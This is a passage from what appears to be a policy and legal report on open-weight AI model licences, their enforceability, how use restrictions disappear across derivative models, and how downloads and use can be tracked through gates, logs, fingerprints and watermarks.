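Acceptance of the licence matters less if copyright protects the model. Someone who copies a protected work needs the owner's permission whether or not they have agreed to anything, so they infringe copyright if they go beyond what the licence permits. Without copyright, the developer has to show that the user entered into a contract.

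#### Notice and acceptance

A form that makes people click "I agree" before they download a model is good evidence that they knew about the terms and accepted them. A link somewhere on the page is much weaker evidence. US courts have generally been sceptical of such linked terms ("browsewrap") unless the user knew about them or clearly should have known. One of the cases that Chae and colleagues cite, *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), resembles an ordinary model download. People had downloaded free software from a page that showed the terms only if they scrolled past the download button, and the court refused to hold them to those terms.

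Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* treats anyone who accesses or uses the model as having agreed to it. That may work for someone who accepted the terms on Meta's download page, but it is much less convincing for someone who got the files from a friend or a file-sharing site and may never have seen the policy.

Hosting services can better inform customers of a model's terms, at least when those customers are businesses. Databricks' *Applicable model developer licenses and terms* lists the licence and use policy for each model it offers, and makes customers responsible for complying with them. But hosts can also add their own terms. NVIDIA lists three sets of terms for its hosted trial of Kimi K3: its trial service terms, its Open Model Agreement and a "Modified MIT License". Moonshot no longer uses that name for the K3 licence, so a customer could read the whole page and still not know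 exactly what Moonshot requires.

#### A right to license

Courts accept that copyright can protect source code. Weights are different because a training program produces them automatically, while copyright generally requires a human author. Henderson and Lemley add that a court could see weights as purely functional, like a procedure, which copyright does not protect. Developers might argue that their many choices about data and training amount to authorship. Chae and colleagues noted in 2026 that there was still no settled precedent.

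A developer that cannot enforce a licence through copyright can try to enforce it as a contract, but US law may block that too. Federal copyright law overrides some claims under state law, a doctrine called pre-emption. Courts in some parts of the country will not enforce a contract that forbids people to copy something copyright does not protect, because the contract would in effect create a private copyright. Courts elsewhere are more willing to enforce such a contract, so whether a licence binds a user could depend on the state.

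A contract also binds only the people who agree to it. If a user posts a model's output online, a stranger can train another model on that text without having agreed to the first model's terms. Henderson and Lemley doubt that other US laws, such as those against breaking digital locks or intruding into computers, would help developers much. They expect terms that restrict competition to be the hardest to enforce, because antitrust law and rules against misusing intellectual property give courts more reasons to reject them. Llama 2's licence had such a term, which barred people from using the model's output to improve other language models. Meta dropped the ban with Llama 3.1.

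These predictions by two scholars concern US law and may not hold in other countries. The doubts are also a problem for open-source developers, because some software licences let people use a work only if they share their changes on the same terms. If weights have no copyright, nobody could enforce that condition on them either.

#### Breach

Some clauses are clear enough for a user to follow, such as a ban on developing chemical weapons. Others leave a lot to interpretation. Meta defines disinformation to include false information that misleads people, whether or not anyone intended it to. Language models often make mistakes, and it is unclear how far this definition would count an unintended error as disinformation.

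A model's behaviour can also conflict with its developer's terms. Henderson and Lemley report that models readily gave medical, legal and financial advice that the terms forbade. An ordinary user who gets a helpful answer to a medical question has little reason to suspect a breach of contract.

#### Detection

Meta acknowledges that it cannot see what people put into a downloaded Llama model or what they get out of it, unless they publish the material or send it to Meta. McDuff and colleagues note that code-scanning software can help find a licensed component inside a product, but is less able to show what the component is being used for. A fingerprint is a hidden trait that identifies a model, and a watermark is a statistical pattern in its output. These newer techniques could help a developer trace suspicious material to its own model, but the developer would still have to identify the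 user and show that the use broke the licence.

#### Remedy

A developer can respond to a breach by ending the user's licence, suing for damages or asking a court to order the user to stop. Ending the licence does not delete the files. The developer can sue only someone it can identify and a court can reach, which rules out many of the people acceptable use policies are meant to stop.

Asking a website to remove files is faster than suing because the developer doesn't have to win a case first. GitHub applied Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023) to a network of 403 repositories because Meta alleged that all or most of the copies infringed its rights to the same extent as the original. Processing a complaint can make material harder to find, but it doesn't establish that the developer owns a copyright.

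### Apache 2.0 with a separate use policy

A developer sometimes publishes a model under Apache 2.0 and puts a list of forbidden uses on its own website. Chae and colleagues consider the two incompatible. Section 2 of Apache 2.0 grants everyone a permanent and irrevocable right to use and change the work. Section 4 lists what people must do when they pass it on, such as keeping the notices, and complying with a use policy is not on the list. (Chae and colleagues also rely on section 9 to show that users need not accept anything, but that section is about redistributors who choose to offer warranties.)

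If a company used an Apache-licensed Qwen model for something on Alibaba's list of restricted high-risk uses, Alibaba could cite its usage policy, but the company would probably have the better argument. The licence that came with the files allows any use, and neither the licence nor the model card mentions the policy.

The policy makes more sense for Alibaba's hosted services. The penalties it names include warnings and removal, which a company can impose on an account holder but not on someone running a model at home.

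Chae and colleagues propose a revised Apache licence with a use policy attached. This would remove the contradiction and give users better notice, but the licence would no longer be open source, and it would still be unclear whether copyright covers model weights. A simpler option is to use a permissive licence and present any further guidance as advice. Microsoft does roughly this with its Phi models. It asks users to obey the law and think carefully about high-risk uses, but does not make this a condition of the licence.

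### The security review in GLM-5.3's licence

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and earlier models under MIT. For GLM-5.3 it wrote its own licence. According to Noze's *GLM-5.3: the weights, the licence and the benchmark method* (2026), the text follows MIT almost word for word, apart from one added condition. A company must pass a security review by Z.ai before it uses the model commercially if both of these are true:

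- The company or an affiliate runs a "Model as a Service" business. This means giving outsiders access to a model, or to tools for fine-tuning it, with meaningful control over its inputs, parameters or training data.
- The combined revenue of the company and its affiliates exceeds $10 billion over any 12 consecutive months.

The definition excludes finished products that use the model for specific features, and services that only relay requests to a model hosted by someone else.

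A hospital group with $12 billion in revenue could run GLM-5.3 for its staff without a review, because it does not sell access to models. A start-up that sells access but earns $50 million a year would not need one either. A cloud company that sells access and earns $40 billion would need a review, apparently even for internal use only, because the clause covers "any commercial purpose".

Most of the usual obstacles to enforcement are smaller against a cloud company. Its lawyers will read the licence, its accounts show whether it exceeds the threshold, and it advertises the models it sells. The wording still leaves some doubt. Brand and Lambert point out that the English text does not define "affiliates", although the equivalent term in the Chinese text has a meaning in Chinese law.

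Z.ai's right to impose the condition is less certain. The licence covers both code and weights, and the case for copyright is stronger for the code. But Henderson and Lemley note that anyone with a model's weights can usually write new software to run it, so a company might avoid using Z.ai's code. The condition would then depend on copyright in the weights or on a contract. A large company may still choose to undergo the review rather than be the first to challenge the condition in court.

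The licence's only special condition applies to some of the world's largest technology companies and does little about misuse. It exempts small hosting services, although they may have fewer staff to watch for abuse, and criminals who run the model on private machines. The near-MIT text does not forbid using GLM-5.3 for hacking, despite the model's worrying skills in that area. Such a clause would add little, because criminal law already forbids breaking into other people's systems.

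There is a reasonable case for starting with the largest cloud services. GLM-5.3 is expensive to run, so many people will use it through a cloud service, and reviewing the largest could protect many of them at once. Z.ai could ask whether a service monitors for attacks, checks customers' identities and blocks abusers. However, the clause lists no criteria and sets no deadline for a decision. Z.ai decides the scope and method, and need only do so "reasonably". It also sells access to GLM-5.3, so it would be reviewing its competitors. Publishing the criteria would make it easier to tell whether a review is a security check or a way to restrict competition.

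For almost everyone else, as Noze observes, the licence works like the MIT licence. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash is released under the MIT licence itself, and by 2 September people had downloaded it 441,348 times, compared with 94,403 for the full model. This difference is weak evidence that the full model's licence put people off, since Flash is also much cheaper to run.

### Attempts at enforcement

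Henderson and Lemley wrote in December 2024 that no developer had gone to court to enforce its terms, although some had suspended accounts on hosted services. They thought developers had had good opportunities to sue. For example, licences for open image generators almost universally prohibit sexual images of people who have not consented, and many users had plainly ignored this. The cost of a lawsuit does not explain the inaction very well, because some of the developers are among the largest companies in the world. In 2025 McDuff and colleagues still described behavioural-use clauses as untested in court.

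In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that used modified open models to make non-consensual nude images. The case relied on California's law against unfair business practices, so the city did not have to prove that anyone owned the weights or had accepted a licence.

In May 2026 Meta sent a legal notice to the Heretic project, whose software removes refusals from language models. Techyon's *Meta Legal Notice Spurs Heretic Project's Recantation of Llama Model Derivatives* and AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response* both report that the project responded by removing its altered Llama models from every repository it controlled. AI Productivity's *Meta Sends Legal Notice to Heretic, an Open-Source LLM Project* reported that the project had not yet said what it would do and that Meta's specific legal claims were not fully public. The claims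 may have included a breach of the ban on removing safety measures.

The notice got a result without a court ruling because Heretic had a public name, an address for complaints and repositories it could be asked to clear. The notice probably had little effect on access to such models, since other people already had copies. In response, Heretic also set up a mirror of its software in Germany and worked on ways to distribute models without relying on any one provider.

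The alleged Chinese military use of Meta's models is a harder case. Özcan and colleagues cite it as evidence that licence terms are difficult to enforce. If the allegation is true, the use clearly breached Meta's licence. But Meta could not observe the breach as it happened, and an American company has little prospect of getting a court to stop a foreign military from using files it already has.

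Meta also allows exceptions to its military ban. It invites government agencies to request permission for uses its terms prohibit, and decides case by case. This gives Meta some say over the governments that ask, but the ban does little to stop a government from using the models without permission.

Moonshot has had more success with its commercial terms. According to Outlook Business, Moonshot was seeking revenue-sharing deals with large US technology companies and had reportedly signed some with smaller cloud platforms. The Chinese firm Chinasoft International confirmed one such deal in July 2026. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so few customers can afford to run it themselves, and most will use a cloud company that Moonshot can easily identify. Cloud companies also want a good relationship with the developer of a popular model, which gives them a reason to sign regardless of how copyright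 law applies. Developers of small models that run on a laptop lack these advantages.

### The open-source objection

The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit organisation that maintains the best-known definition of open source, objects to use restrictions in principle. Its definition does not allow a licence to discriminate against any "field of endeavour", so a licence that bans military use does not qualify. The objection draws on the free software movement, which holds that people should be free to run a program for any purpose, study it, change it and share it. Noze considers that GLM-5.3's licence also fails the definition, because some companies need Z.ai's approval to use the model.

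Developers can combine software from hundreds of sources because they know in advance what a standard open-source licence allows. If every source had its own list of forbidden uses, they would have to compare all the lists and guess how each author would interpret them. The restrictions on AI models do differ. According to Chae and colleagues' comparison, Google's policy for Gemma restricts sexually explicit content, DeepSeek's older licence bans military use, and the licence for Stable Diffusion restricts some medical and legal uses.

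The restrictions can also exclude people for reasons unrelated to harm. *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, cites the Llama 4 licence, which withholds rights to the multimodal models (which handle images as well as text) from residents of the European Union and companies based there. Meta says a company based elsewhere can still sell products built on those models to European customers. The rule so limits who may build with the models but does little to protect Europeans from them.

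McDuff and colleagues accept that behavioural-use licences contradict the open-source freedoms, but argue that they should be available to developers who want them, without being compulsory. They also think incompatible lists are a manageable problem. Most of the licences they examined drew on a fairly short list of 25 clauses, often with similar wording, and standard clauses could make them more alike. Stability AI and DeepSeek have both switched between restrictive and open licences, which McDuff and colleagues attribute partly to uncertainty over clauses that nobody has standardised or tested.

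They argue that enforcement most urgently needs better tools to detect violations, including public channels for complaints. Such tools would address a real weakness, but they do not answer Henderson and Lemley, because a developer might only learn about more violations that it has no legal right to stop. The tools would be more useful if hosting platforms or public authorities acted on the evidence, as San Francisco did under its own legal powers.

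Terms of use can still influence companies that intend to obey them. *Unlocking the Weights*, by the law firm Cooley, advises businesses to check before deployment whether a licence permits their intended use. A careful company may drop a forbidden project without any threat of a lawsuit. But the burden then falls mainly on cautious users, including researchers who worry that a vague clause might cover their work. Limits on conduct are easier to justify when they are clear and cover things that nearly everyone already considers wrong.

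Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislators to decide which uses of AI to forbid, and would have developers rely more on technical safeguards. California has tried a mixture of the two. Its AI Transparency Act requires developers of certain generative AI systems to embed hidden labels in the content those systems produce. Developers that license a system to others must require by contract that the labelling keeps working. A developer that learns a licensee has disabled it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the Act then requires the licensee to stop using the system. Because that duty comes from legislation, it has a firmer legal basis than a private licence, although someone still has to notice that the labels are gone.

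## What happens to conditions when a model is copied and modified

When someone modifies a model and uploads the result, the new weights keep most of the original model's abilities, but the original licence is not copied automatically. The uploader has to add the terms by hand, and many do not.

### Following one restriction

Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 incorporates an acceptable use policy that bans military use. DeepSeek fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter version on answers from its MIT-licensed model R1 and published the result as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

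According to Chae and colleagues, both the MIT licence and the original model's terms apply to DeepSeek's distilled models. DeepSeek's licence note, which Novita AI reproduces, puts the weights under MIT, but further down it lists one of these models as derived from Llama 3.1 and originally under Meta's licence. To find Meta's ban on military use, a reader has to finish the note, look up Meta's licence and then open the use policy.

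People who passed on or used the model recorded its terms differently. NVIDIA, which hosts it, lists both licences and adds the words "Built with Llama". Unsloth AI's re-uploaded copy on Hugging Face, *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B*, has only the Llama 3.1 label. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), which reports experiments on compressed versions of the model, lists it as MIT. Someone relying on the paper's listing would have no reason to think military use was forbidden.

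If someone then merges the compressed copy with an unrestricted model by averaging their weights, and a programmer builds an application on the result, the ban has to be passed down through four people.

| Version | Who has to act | What they have to restate |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | The developer who trained it | Meta's terms alongside their own, and the name of the parent model |
| Compressed | The person who uploads the smaller file | Both sets of terms, although they added no training |
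| Merged | The person who combines the models | The terms of every parent, including any that conflict |
| Application | The programmer, if the product includes the weights | The model's terms, separately from the licence for the program's own code |

Losing the record of a restriction is different from breaking it. A translation service built on the merged model might contain no trace of Meta's licence but still comply with the ban on military use, because it has nothing to do with the military. An army could break the ban using a copy of Llama downloaded from Meta's own page, where the policy is posted.

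Some licences also make passing on the terms a duty in itself. Google's terms for earlier Gemma models, quoted in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), require anyone who distributes a derivative to give each recipient a copy of the agreement. A person who leaves it out breaks that duty even if nobody ever misuses the model. (Whether a court would enforce any of these terms is a separate question.)

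It is not always clear which changes create a derivative. Chae and colleagues point out that the word could cover fine-tuned models, models trained on another model's output, and perhaps the output itself. *Assessing the Reusability of Public Speech Resources for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives the example of Central Kurdish speech models that researchers fine-tuned from F5-TTS, a speech system whose code has an MIT licence but whose weights are for non-commercial use only. The researchers released their models under a Creative Commons licence that also forbids sharing altered versions. A developer who wants to correct how the models read numbers, or convert them to run on a phone, cannot tell whether publishing the result is allowed.

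### How quickly the record disappears

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, measured the loss of use restrictions across 2,142,823 public model repositories on Hugging Face, using data from October 2025. They used structured fields, model cards and repository names to identify 1,033,781 links between a parent model and a model derived from it. They then selected 1,916 models that had use restrictions and no parents, and traced 133,812 descendants over up to ten steps.

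A rule-based program checked each licence for restrictions, for example by looking for "must not" near a word such as "military". If a repository named a known licence but had no licence file, the program used the standard text. In a test on 200 licence texts, the program found 81 of the 89 restrictive ones and wrongly flagged three others.

The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved about every 1.31 steps. As a formula, the share remaining after n steps is

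S(n) = 2^(−n/1.31)

| Steps from the original model (n) | n/1.31 | Share still showing a restriction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 59% |
| 2 | 1.53 | 35% |
| 3 | 2.29 | 20% |
| 7 | 5.34 | 2.5% |

Each step keeps about 59% of what remained after the previous one. The figures in the table come from a curve that fits the averages closely, but they do not predict what will happen to any particular model.

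#### The seven-generation boundary

Xu and colleagues also found that, beyond seven generations, at least 80% of descendants lack enough public evidence for anyone to determine whether a restriction applies. This does not follow from the half-life. It comes from a separate measure, for which they sorted the descendants into four groups:

- **Missing:** the model has no usable licence information of its own.
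- **Ambiguous:** the model has a licence, but an ancestor's is missing, or it merges restricted and unrestricted parents without enough evidence to settle which terms apply.
- **Inconsistent:** the model has a permissive label although an ancestor's licence expressly passes its restrictions on to derivatives.
- **Decidable:** the evidence is sufficient and none of these problems arises.

Inconsistent and decidable models both count as auditable, because an outsider can reach a conclusion about them. A model with a clear MIT label and fully documented ancestors can therefore be auditable even after it has lost the restriction, while a model that still displays the restriction is ambiguous if one of its other ancestors has no licence. The half-life uses every pairing of an original model with a descendant, whereas the auditable share counts each descendant once.

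The auditable share was 38% after one step, rose above 50% at some points between steps two and four, then fell to 26% at step six and 9% at step seven. Xu and colleagues had set their cut-off at 20%, and the share first fell below it at step seven. The "at least 80%" figure comes from that cut-off. The measured share without enough evidence at step seven was 91%.

With a cut-off of 40%, the boundary would come after one step rather than seven. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that only 7% of model downloads went to systems with two or more rounds of derivation, so most of the practical benefit would come from fixing the problem at the first copy.

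#### How far to trust the figures

The data cover one platform at one time and leave out access-restricted repositories. The family tree also contains mistakes. Xu and colleagues compared a sample of their links with an AI model's reading of the same pages, and about 94% agreed. If errors were independent, about a third of seven-step chains would contain at least one false link. A false link can make a restriction seem to disappear from a model it never covered. Such errors may exaggerate the loss in long chains, but they cannot explain most of the drop at the first step.

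Merging models adds a smaller problem. Among 3,304 merged models with at least one restricted parent, 6.6% of those with both restricted and unrestricted parents had a permissive licence, compared with 4.5% of those whose assessed parents were all restricted. The difference remained after Xu and colleagues adjusted for the number of parents and other factors, although they could not fully account for the models' age.

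Xu and colleagues also compared models with software packages on PyPI, the main public collection of Python software, where packages list their dependencies in machine-readable form. In chains starting from packages with strict sharing requirements, average licence restrictiveness fell from 1.00 to 0.53 after one step, then levelled off at between 0.30 and 0.42 in steps three to five. They conclude that the collapse comes from the way people derive models and is not inevitable in open communities. The comparison supports this only loosely, because it measures how strict a licence is and not whether an outsider can audit it. Software also loses about half its restrictiveness at the first step, so explicit lists of dependencies seem to help mainly further down the chain.

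### From model to application

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, examined what happens when programmers build models into software. From 1,627,519 models listed in April 2025, they chose 9,112 with more than 20 likes and searched GitHub for Python files that named them. They kept only code that called a model rather than just mentioning it in a comment, which left 136,375 repositories using 6,999 models. They identified the applications' licences with ScanCode, a program that recognises licence texts.

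They compared 362,424 pairings of a model's licence with an application's and judged 128,568 (35.5%) to be in conflict. In almost all of these conflicts, the model had a more restrictive licence and the application had a permissive one. In 85% of the conflicts, the model's licence was a specialised machine-learning licence, such as one with use restrictions, and the application's was permissive. Only 0.4% of the licences in applications using such models were specialised machine-learning licences.

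The result depends heavily on which licences count as compatible. The conflict rate was 3.2% under the European Commission's compatibility table and 1.1% under one from an earlier academic study. Jewitt and colleagues argue that the older tables miss restrictions specific to AI. That is a good reason to update the tables, but it does not show that every additional conflict is a breach.

A programmer can put their own code under the MIT licence without claiming to relicense the model. Jewitt and colleagues recognise this, but say that the application must still include the model's terms. Many Python programs, however, contain only an instruction to download the model from Hugging Face. The programmer then distributes no weights, and the original terms remain on the model's page, where the user may not see them. The 35.5% is therefore better evidence that records get lost than that people break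 restrictions. Jewitt and colleagues did not check whether the applications did anything the models' licences forbid.

The comparison behind the figure is also wrong wherever someone mislabelled a model or ScanCode missed a licence.

### Permissive licences without their text

Even the mild conditions in permissive licences get lost. In a second audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, the same five researchers (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) looked at models labelled with the permissive licences MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD-3-Clause. They checked whether the models came with the licence text and copyright notice that anyone passing them on must keep.

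The researchers traced chains from a training dataset through a model to an application. This excluded most models on Hugging Face, because only 7.1% named their training data. The researchers also required some sign of public interest in the models and applications. The chains in which every part had one of the three licence labels contained 4,077 models. Of these, 95.8% lacked the full licence text, which was counted as present if ScanCode matched at least 90% of it. Only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of the applications on GitHub.

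Large organisations did no better. The researchers found both items in seven of the 462 models and datasets they checked from 15 prominent organisations. The design of the sites is probably part of the reason. On GitHub, people expect to see a separate licence file, while on Hugging Face a developer can enter a licence name in the model card instead.

The researchers then took models that included both items and looked for their copyright notices in the applications that used them. They found the notice in 121 of 2,104 model-application pairs, or 5.75%. They ignored punctuation and capitalisation but otherwise required an exact match, so they would have missed a reworded credit. Their search for licence files was also imperfect. It found at least some of the licence information in 93.6% of a sample of 1,089 repositories. These errors are too small to account for the 95.8%. As in the first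 audit, though, an application that downloads the model separately may not need to include the notice.

Jewitt and colleagues warn that a missing licence text makes the permission legally unclear and could leave a user with no licence. That danger seems remote for a model on its developer's own page, since the developer chose the "MIT" label and would find it awkward to sue someone who relied on it. The missing text matters more to people who build on the model. For example, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a popular model for comparing the meaning of sentences, had an Apache 2.0 label but no licence text. In the audit, 907 applications depended on it, and their programmers had no licence text to copy from its repository.

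### Keeping the terms attached

#### Automatic inheritance

A hosting platform could fill in a missing licence from the parent model. Xu and colleagues simulated this on their family tree of models, varying the share of models without a clear licence to which the platform applied the rule. One version of the rule gave a model the strictest licence among its ancestors. Another gave it a licence only when its ancestors' licences matched, and worked almost as well.

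Many models had no ancestor with a usable licence, so it worked better to require a definite status for every selected model and to treat a model as restricted if it had nothing to inherit.

| Share of unclear models covered | Average boundary with inheritance from the strictest ancestor | Average boundary with a mandatory declaration |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7.0 steps | 7.3 steps |
| 50% | 7.0 steps | 8.5 steps |
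| 75% | 8.5 steps | 19.8 steps |
| 100% | More than 30 steps | More than 30 steps |

At 75% coverage, individual simulations differ widely from the average because the result depends on which models the platform happens to cover. The simulation also counts a model as settled once it has a label, even if the label is wrong. For example, a hobbyist who forgot to choose a licence may have meant to allow everything, but the mandatory rule would mark the model as restricted. A platform could reduce such mistakes by suggesting the parent model's licence during upload and asking the person to confirm it.

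#### Inferring what people left out

In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) studied 317,133 language models and found empty more than half of the fields for the licence and the method of reuse, meaning how someone made the model from its parent. Their system tries to predict the missing entries from a model's tags and the names of the settings in its configuration file, which the standard loading software needs to run the model.

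After Ajibode and colleagues filled the gaps with predictions, the number of licence chains they could trace rose from 60,965 to 131,356. The share of licence patterns with an incompatibility rose only from 34.8% to 36.8%. If the predictions are good, this suggests that many more conflicts of a familiar kind go unseen because records are missing. But a predicted licence gives nobody permission, and a configuration file describes how a model is built, not what its developer allows. The method is more useful for choosing which models a person should check, or for showing uploaders a prediction as they upload a model, as the researchers suggest.

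#### Conflict checkers

For their 2025 audit, Jewitt and colleagues built LicenseRec, a program that represents almost 200 licence terms as permissions, duties and prohibitions. It reports a conflict if one licence requires something another forbids, then looks for a licence for the new work that would satisfy all the upstream licences. It found at least one such licence for 86.4% of the conflicts between models and applications.

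That figure means a compatible licence existed. Nobody changed the applications' licences to test the advice, and the programmers might not have wanted the alternatives. Some conflicts can't be solved by choosing another licence for the product. If a component forbids commercial use and the product is commercial, the programmer has to replace the component or get permission. A checker also needs accurate licence labels, so it works best after the platform has asked uploaders to supply them.

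#### Bills of materials

A bill of materials lists the parts of a product. For an AI system, it can record each model and dataset, with its source and licence, in a form that software can read. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of minimum entries. The entries include the model's licence, the models it was derived from, a hash of its files, the licences of its datasets and a signature from whoever compiled the record.

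The licence entry can be just a link, so a company's software could detect that Llama has a special licence but not that it bans military use. For software to check uses automatically, the record would need a separate entry for each restriction, or a standard code that a checker such as LicenseRec could interpret.

Programs can already generate these records, but the records are often incomplete. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, generated them for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The average completeness score was 54.31 out of 100, and part of that score came from basic entries such as the model's name, which the program could always fill. A licence appeared in 71,640 records (73%) and a training dataset in 38,542 (39%). The program took its information from the repository, so it could not recover a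 restriction that an earlier uploader had left out.

#### Records that travel with the weights

Xu and colleagues propose embedding a machine-readable chain of licences in the weights, or having platforms keep a registry of derivations that does not depend on each uploader's model card. Signed records could show who added each entry. These ideas address the cause of the loss more directly than a better model card would, but they are largely untested at this scale.

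A record embedded in a model's file would help honest developers most. Someone who wants to hide the model's origin can delete the record or convert the weights to another format, although a fingerprint in the model's behaviour may still identify its parent. A registry is harder to erase but covers only models uploaded to participating platforms. It would also need a way to correct mistakes, since a false parent link could wrongly attach a restriction to thousands of models.

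## Recording who downloads a model and how it is used

A registry of parent models can show where a file came from, but not who has a copy or what they are doing with it. Tracking that requires three other kinds of record. An access record lists who obtained a component, a usage log shows what someone did with it, and an incident report describes harm or a near miss noticed afterwards.

| Record | Who can keep it | What it contains | When it ends |
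|---|---|---|---|
| Access record | The developer or hosting platform | Name, email address, date, agreement to terms | When someone passes the files on |
| Usage log | Whoever runs the model | Prompts, answers, times, account details | When the operator deletes it; some operators never start one |
| Incident report | Victims, users, deployers, researchers, public databases | What went wrong and, with luck, which model was involved | No fixed end; a report can come years after release |

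Suppose a fraudster uses an open-weight model to write emails that impersonate a bank. The access record may contain the fraudster's name, but nothing would distinguish it from thousands of others. A usage log would show the emails, but the fraudster controls the computer running the model and has no reason to keep one. The bank's customers can report the emails but probably cannot tell which model wrote them. To trace the fraud through the model, an investigator would have to connect the access record, the usage log and the customers' reports.

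### Hosted services, gated downloads and open downloads

The operator of a hosted service can hold all three records itself. It can match a complaint to a conversation and the conversation to an account, then close the account.

| | Hosted service | Gated download | Open download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who obtained it | Account details | Details the user gave once | The developer sees a download count |
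| What they did with it | Prompts and answers | Nothing | Nothing |
| What the developer can do about abuse | Limit or close the account, change the model | Refuse further downloads | Ask platforms to remove public copies |

Even a provider that hosts its own model cannot fully see how it is used. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for NIST, the US standards institute, collects such problems from 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants. When another company builds an app on a hosted model, the provider may not know what the app does with the answers. Logs also record what people asked for but not why. For example, a request to explain some malware could come from a student, a security analyst or a thief. Anthropic cannot be certain of users' intentions even with Clio, its tool for finding patterns in conversations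 with its models.

### How a gate works

Developers who release a model on Hugging Face can require users to log in and agree to share their username and email address before getting access. This gate is off by default. When it is on, everyone who agrees gets access immediately unless the developer chooses to approve each request by hand, according to Hugging Face's *Gated models*. The developer can also add questions about the user's company, country or intended use. Hugging Face's *Gated datasets* describes the same system for training data.

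The developer can download a list of everyone who asked for access, with each person's name and email address and the time and status of their request. The list doesn't record downloads, so the developer can't tell from it whether someone who clicked "Agree" went on to copy every file or none of them.

A gate with automatic approval barely checks identity, because nobody reads the answers before the user gets the files. Banks check customers' claims against documents, a process called "know your customer". A developer that wants something similar has to do the checking itself and then approve the user on Hugging Face, a step it can automate. Meta at first took requests for Llama 2 on its own website. It still reviews each person's details, which can take a few days, according to Llama's *Hugging Face* download guide.

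Access is granted to individuals, never to a whole organisation. One engineer can download a model and put it on a server for 40 colleagues, and the developer will have only the engineer's name. The developer can later block that engineer without notice, but this only prevents further downloads from the gated page, and the copy on the server will still work.

Users have to do little to download Apertus 1.5, a Swiss model with unusually full documentation. The smaller model's download page, swiss-ai's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, requires users to confirm that they have read and accept the Apache 2.0 licence and the project's acceptable use policy. They also share their email address and username, under a separate privacy policy. Xu and colleagues, who built Apertus, say these steps are meant to record that users accepted the policy and to help the project reach deployers with updates.

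Whether or not the acceptance would hold up in court, the contact list lets the project email users about new weights. These updates matter because people can ask the project to remove their personal data. The project tries to handle these requests by improving its data filters and releasing new weights at least twice a year, and it strongly advises users to replace their copies every six months. It does not currently provide a filter for the model's answers, so a company that misses an update may go on running a model trained on data that somebody has since asked the project to remove. The project can't make the company switch.

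### Copies outside the gate

Apache 2.0 allows anyone to redistribute Apertus, so ungated copies are to be expected. One user published the earlier Apertus 1.0 as *Apertus 8B 2509 ungated*, describing it as the same model without the "privacy-violating gating mechanism". The page reproduces the use policy, but the Swiss project gets no record of who downloads this copy and cannot send them updates.

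Another user, by contrast, added a gate to *Apertus 1.5 8B*, a text-only conversion of the newer model, to mirror the original, again with automatic approval. Hugging Face shares contact details with the owner of the page a person downloads from, so the converter now has a list of users that the Swiss project doesn't have, and neither list is complete.

These two examples show that a gate on a freely licensed model works only if everyone who republishes the model chooses to keep the gate, though they don't show which practice is more common. A commenter in *Apertus*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, argued that people who receive a redistributed copy need only comply with Apache 2.0 and do not have to accept the use policy.

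A gate can hold for longer if the licence forbids redistribution and few people get in. If each of n users independently has a probability p of passing the files on, the chance that nobody does is

(1 − p)^n

If p is 0.1%, the chance is 95% for 50 users, 37% for 1,000 and under 1% for 5,000. The 0.1% is an invented figure, and real users vary a great deal. A gate therefore suits a short trial with selected researchers much better than a popular release. Hugging Face notes that developers commonly use gates to give early access to research models before a wider release.

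### Why the developer's view ends at download

Software can run a model's weights without contacting the developer, and an ordinary download contains nothing that sends information back. One participant in the NIST workshops described open-weight models as "harder to monitor and impossible to retract".

Often somebody else can see what is happening. A company that runs a customer-service chatbot on open weights may log every conversation, but the developer learns about them only if the company shares what it finds. Rao and colleagues collected several reasons why companies don't:

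- Logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent.
- Companies have promised confidentiality to their business customers.
- Disclosure could reveal trade secrets or invite lawsuits.
- Companies gain little from reporting their own failures.

A complaint may also have to pass through several organisations. For example, a customer might complain to an app maker that rents the model from a cloud company, which downloaded it from Hugging Face. Each organisation has to decide that the complaint is worth forwarding and work out where to send it. The logs may be scattered too, because large services run on many machines that record events separately.

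A workshop participant said that many organisations were not monitoring for breaches of their terms, including the use of fine-tuned models to generate child sexual abuse material. Rao and colleagues, who report the remark, worked from notes of anonymous comments, so it is a warning from someone in the field and not a measurement. They also cite research that found developers publish little about how they respond to violations or whether users can appeal.

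### Fingerprints and watermarks

A developer can build a fingerprint (a hidden identifying trait) into a model before release. An investigator can also compare a suspect model with known ones to infer which it came from. A watermark is a signal in the text, images or sound that a model produces, which a detector can look for later.

Neither identifies a person. If the bank in the earlier example found a watermark in the fraudulent emails, it would learn which model had probably written them, but it would still have to find out who was running that model.

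According to Tse and colleagues, fingerprints and watermarks are harder to maintain in open weights than in a hosted service. A hosted provider can add a watermark on its own servers as the model generates text. With open weights, the user controls the software that generates the text, so the watermark has to come from the weights, and later changes to them may remove it. Tse and colleagues conclude that people can defeat both methods with some effort, but that the methods still make anonymous misuse harder. They give no detection or error rates, which a developer would need before relying on either method.

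The anonymous model Ox Alpha was correctly identified from its responses, but one case is too few to estimate how often such a method would identify the wrong developer.

Watermark detectors can make mistakes even when nobody has tampered with the mark. Suppose a watermark divides tokens into two equal groups and makes the model favour one of them. Ordinary text should take about half its tokens from that group. For a text of n tokens, of which f are from the favoured group, the detector calculates

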